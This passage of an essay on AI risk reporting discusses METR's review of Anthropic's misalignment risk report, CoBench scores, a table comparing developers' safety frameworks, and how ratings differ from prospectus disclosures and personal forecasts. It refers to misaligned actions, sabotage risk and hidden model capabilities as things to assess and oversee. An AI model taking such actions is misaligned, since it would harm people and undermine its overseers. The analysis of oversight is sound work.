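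Despite this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed if it had only the report to go on, but it relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating an important field (METR, 2026). A company can reach a correct conclusion with a poor argument, but if it relies on the same argument for its next model, it may not have months of public use to reveal a mistake.

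METR suggests changes to Anthropic's employee survey that would take little effort. Anthropic could add an answer such as "less than 1%", or let people enter any percentage. It could survey more employees, use neutral wording, and report how long each person had worked with the model. METR also wants the company to publish earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficiently its training methods use computing power and how much it spends on research.

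METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from this review and, during this trial of the process, to block its publication. Anthropic did neither, and it allowed METR to tell the public that a review was under way. Still, a reader who sees only published reviews can't know how a company's veto affects what the reviewer writes. METR wants to limit the company's control to redactions in future.

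The process was also slow for a fast-moving field. METR began its review on March 6 and published it in May. By then Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to selected customers, and the review did not apply to that model.

Anthropic's August report used a more informative measure called CoBench, the share of problems from the company's past work, all eventually solved by its staff, that a model can trace to their cause. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Although the score isn't a probability of catastrophe, it lets readers see that Model 2 is about 22 points short of that level, or nearly three more improvements the size of the latest one. They couldn't have learned this from an estimate of "less than 50%".

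### The case for publishing anyway

Every criticism above depends on information that Anthropic voluntarily published or disclosed. METR could identify the missing survey answer only because Anthropic gave it details of the survey, and thezvi could point to the shared assumption about covert capabilities because Anthropic had written it down. Nobody could find such faults if a company published only the word "low".

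Thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but changed his mind because they disclose a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. The August report moderately improved his overall view of the company, but he found its safety arguments weaker than he had expected, which slightly reduced his confidence that the risk was low. Both reactions are reasonable, because an honest account of a weak argument is good evidence that the company is candid but does little to show that its models are safe.

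In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency and hopes other companies will adopt them. GovAI also notes that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. Anthropic published them as part of a policy that no longer commits it to meeting its highest safety standards regardless of what competitors do, and GovAI worries that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

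The policy also includes some of what a good risk statement should cover. It makes clear who accepts the risk by requiring the chief executive and a designated "Responsible Scaling Officer" to approve each report. If the decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic's February sabotage rating covered both the risk its models added and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices.

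### What other developers state

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI mostly describe the conditions under which they will release a model. The table compares their 2025 frameworks with Anthropic's 2026 reports and policy:

| Developer | Event | Exposure | Range for the probability | Limit | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misaligned actions that make a global catastrophe much more likely | Models in use on a stated date, with no period of time | None | Capability thresholds | Three to six months, or a significantly more capable model |
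| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None | None | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | A change in use that makes the old assessment inapplicable |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | None | None | Risk at an "acceptable level" | Meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Restricted queries in a test | None | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 | Yearly review of the framework, which California requires |

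xAI's limit is the only one that someone could compare directly with a measured failure rate. But it limits how often a model answers forbidden questions, not how often anyone gets hurt. A model that answered 4% of such questions would pass, though a person who asked 25 of them would get one answer on average. Whether that leads to 100 deaths depends on what the answer contains and who is asking, so the limit and the event in that row measure different things.

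OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, set limits that concern harm but can't be measured. Two reviewers could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. Only Anthropic gives an overall rating of the remaining risk, but it doesn't say which rating would make it stop.

Companies can be much more precise about ordinary failures, as OpenAI was in its forecasts from replayed conversations. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe that way, but a developer could still fill in every column of the table. With invented figures, Anthropic's rating might become:

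*Between July 15 and January 15, the chance that misaligned actions by our models raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. We will restrict the models if the upper figure exceeds 1 in 500. This estimate lapses if we start using a significantly more capable model or discover that a safeguard was switched off.*

The range is wide because the evidence is poor. Readers could still use it to check whether the estimate had changed in the next report and whether the company had kept its promise. The European Commission's code of practice would allow a company to describe the risk in words instead of giving a range.

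### A rating, a prospectus and a personal forecast

Very different statements about AI risk can all be true because they address different questions, though people sometimes quote them as contradictory. Anthropic rates the misalignment risk from its current models "low". Its 2026 filing for a share offering lists risk factors without giving their probabilities. One Anthropic employee has estimated a chance of over 10% that AI kills all humans.

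The rating covers particular models on a particular date, with their safeguards in place. It excludes the company's future models, except for the risk that current models might corrupt them. The employee's figure is a personal judgement about AI in general, so it includes future systems and other developers' mistakes. Someone can consistently believe that today's models are very unlikely to cause a disaster and that much more powerful ones have a substantial chance of doing so.

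American securities rules require a share-offering document to describe the main risks to an investment, but not to estimate how likely they are. Investors may sue over a danger that the company left out, so its lawyers have good reason to include even remote ones. Readers can therefore infer that somebody thought a listed catastrophe worth disclosing, but very little about its probability. The listed risks are also risks to shareholders, who could lose everything in a lawsuit that harmed nobody else.

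The employee's estimate is relevant to the rating in one way, because the February report measured severity as a proportional increase in the likelihood of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that current models raise that likelihood by half. If the likelihood starts at 10%, this adds 1 in 20,000 to the total risk, but if it starts at 0.1%, this adds only 1 in 2 million. The same "low" rating could therefore cover levels of expected harm that differ a hundredfold, depending on a starting likelihood that people at the same company may well disagree about.

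Businesses that only use AI also have to tell investors about it. A 2026 study of UK annual reports found that 41.2% of them mentioned AI risk in 2025, but only 4.3% of all reports did so substantively. The customer-service company's disclosure would not be substantive if it said only that its AI systems "may make errors that harm our reputation". To give investors something specific to question, the company could print the expected rate, the limit and the worst likely loss from its own risk statement.
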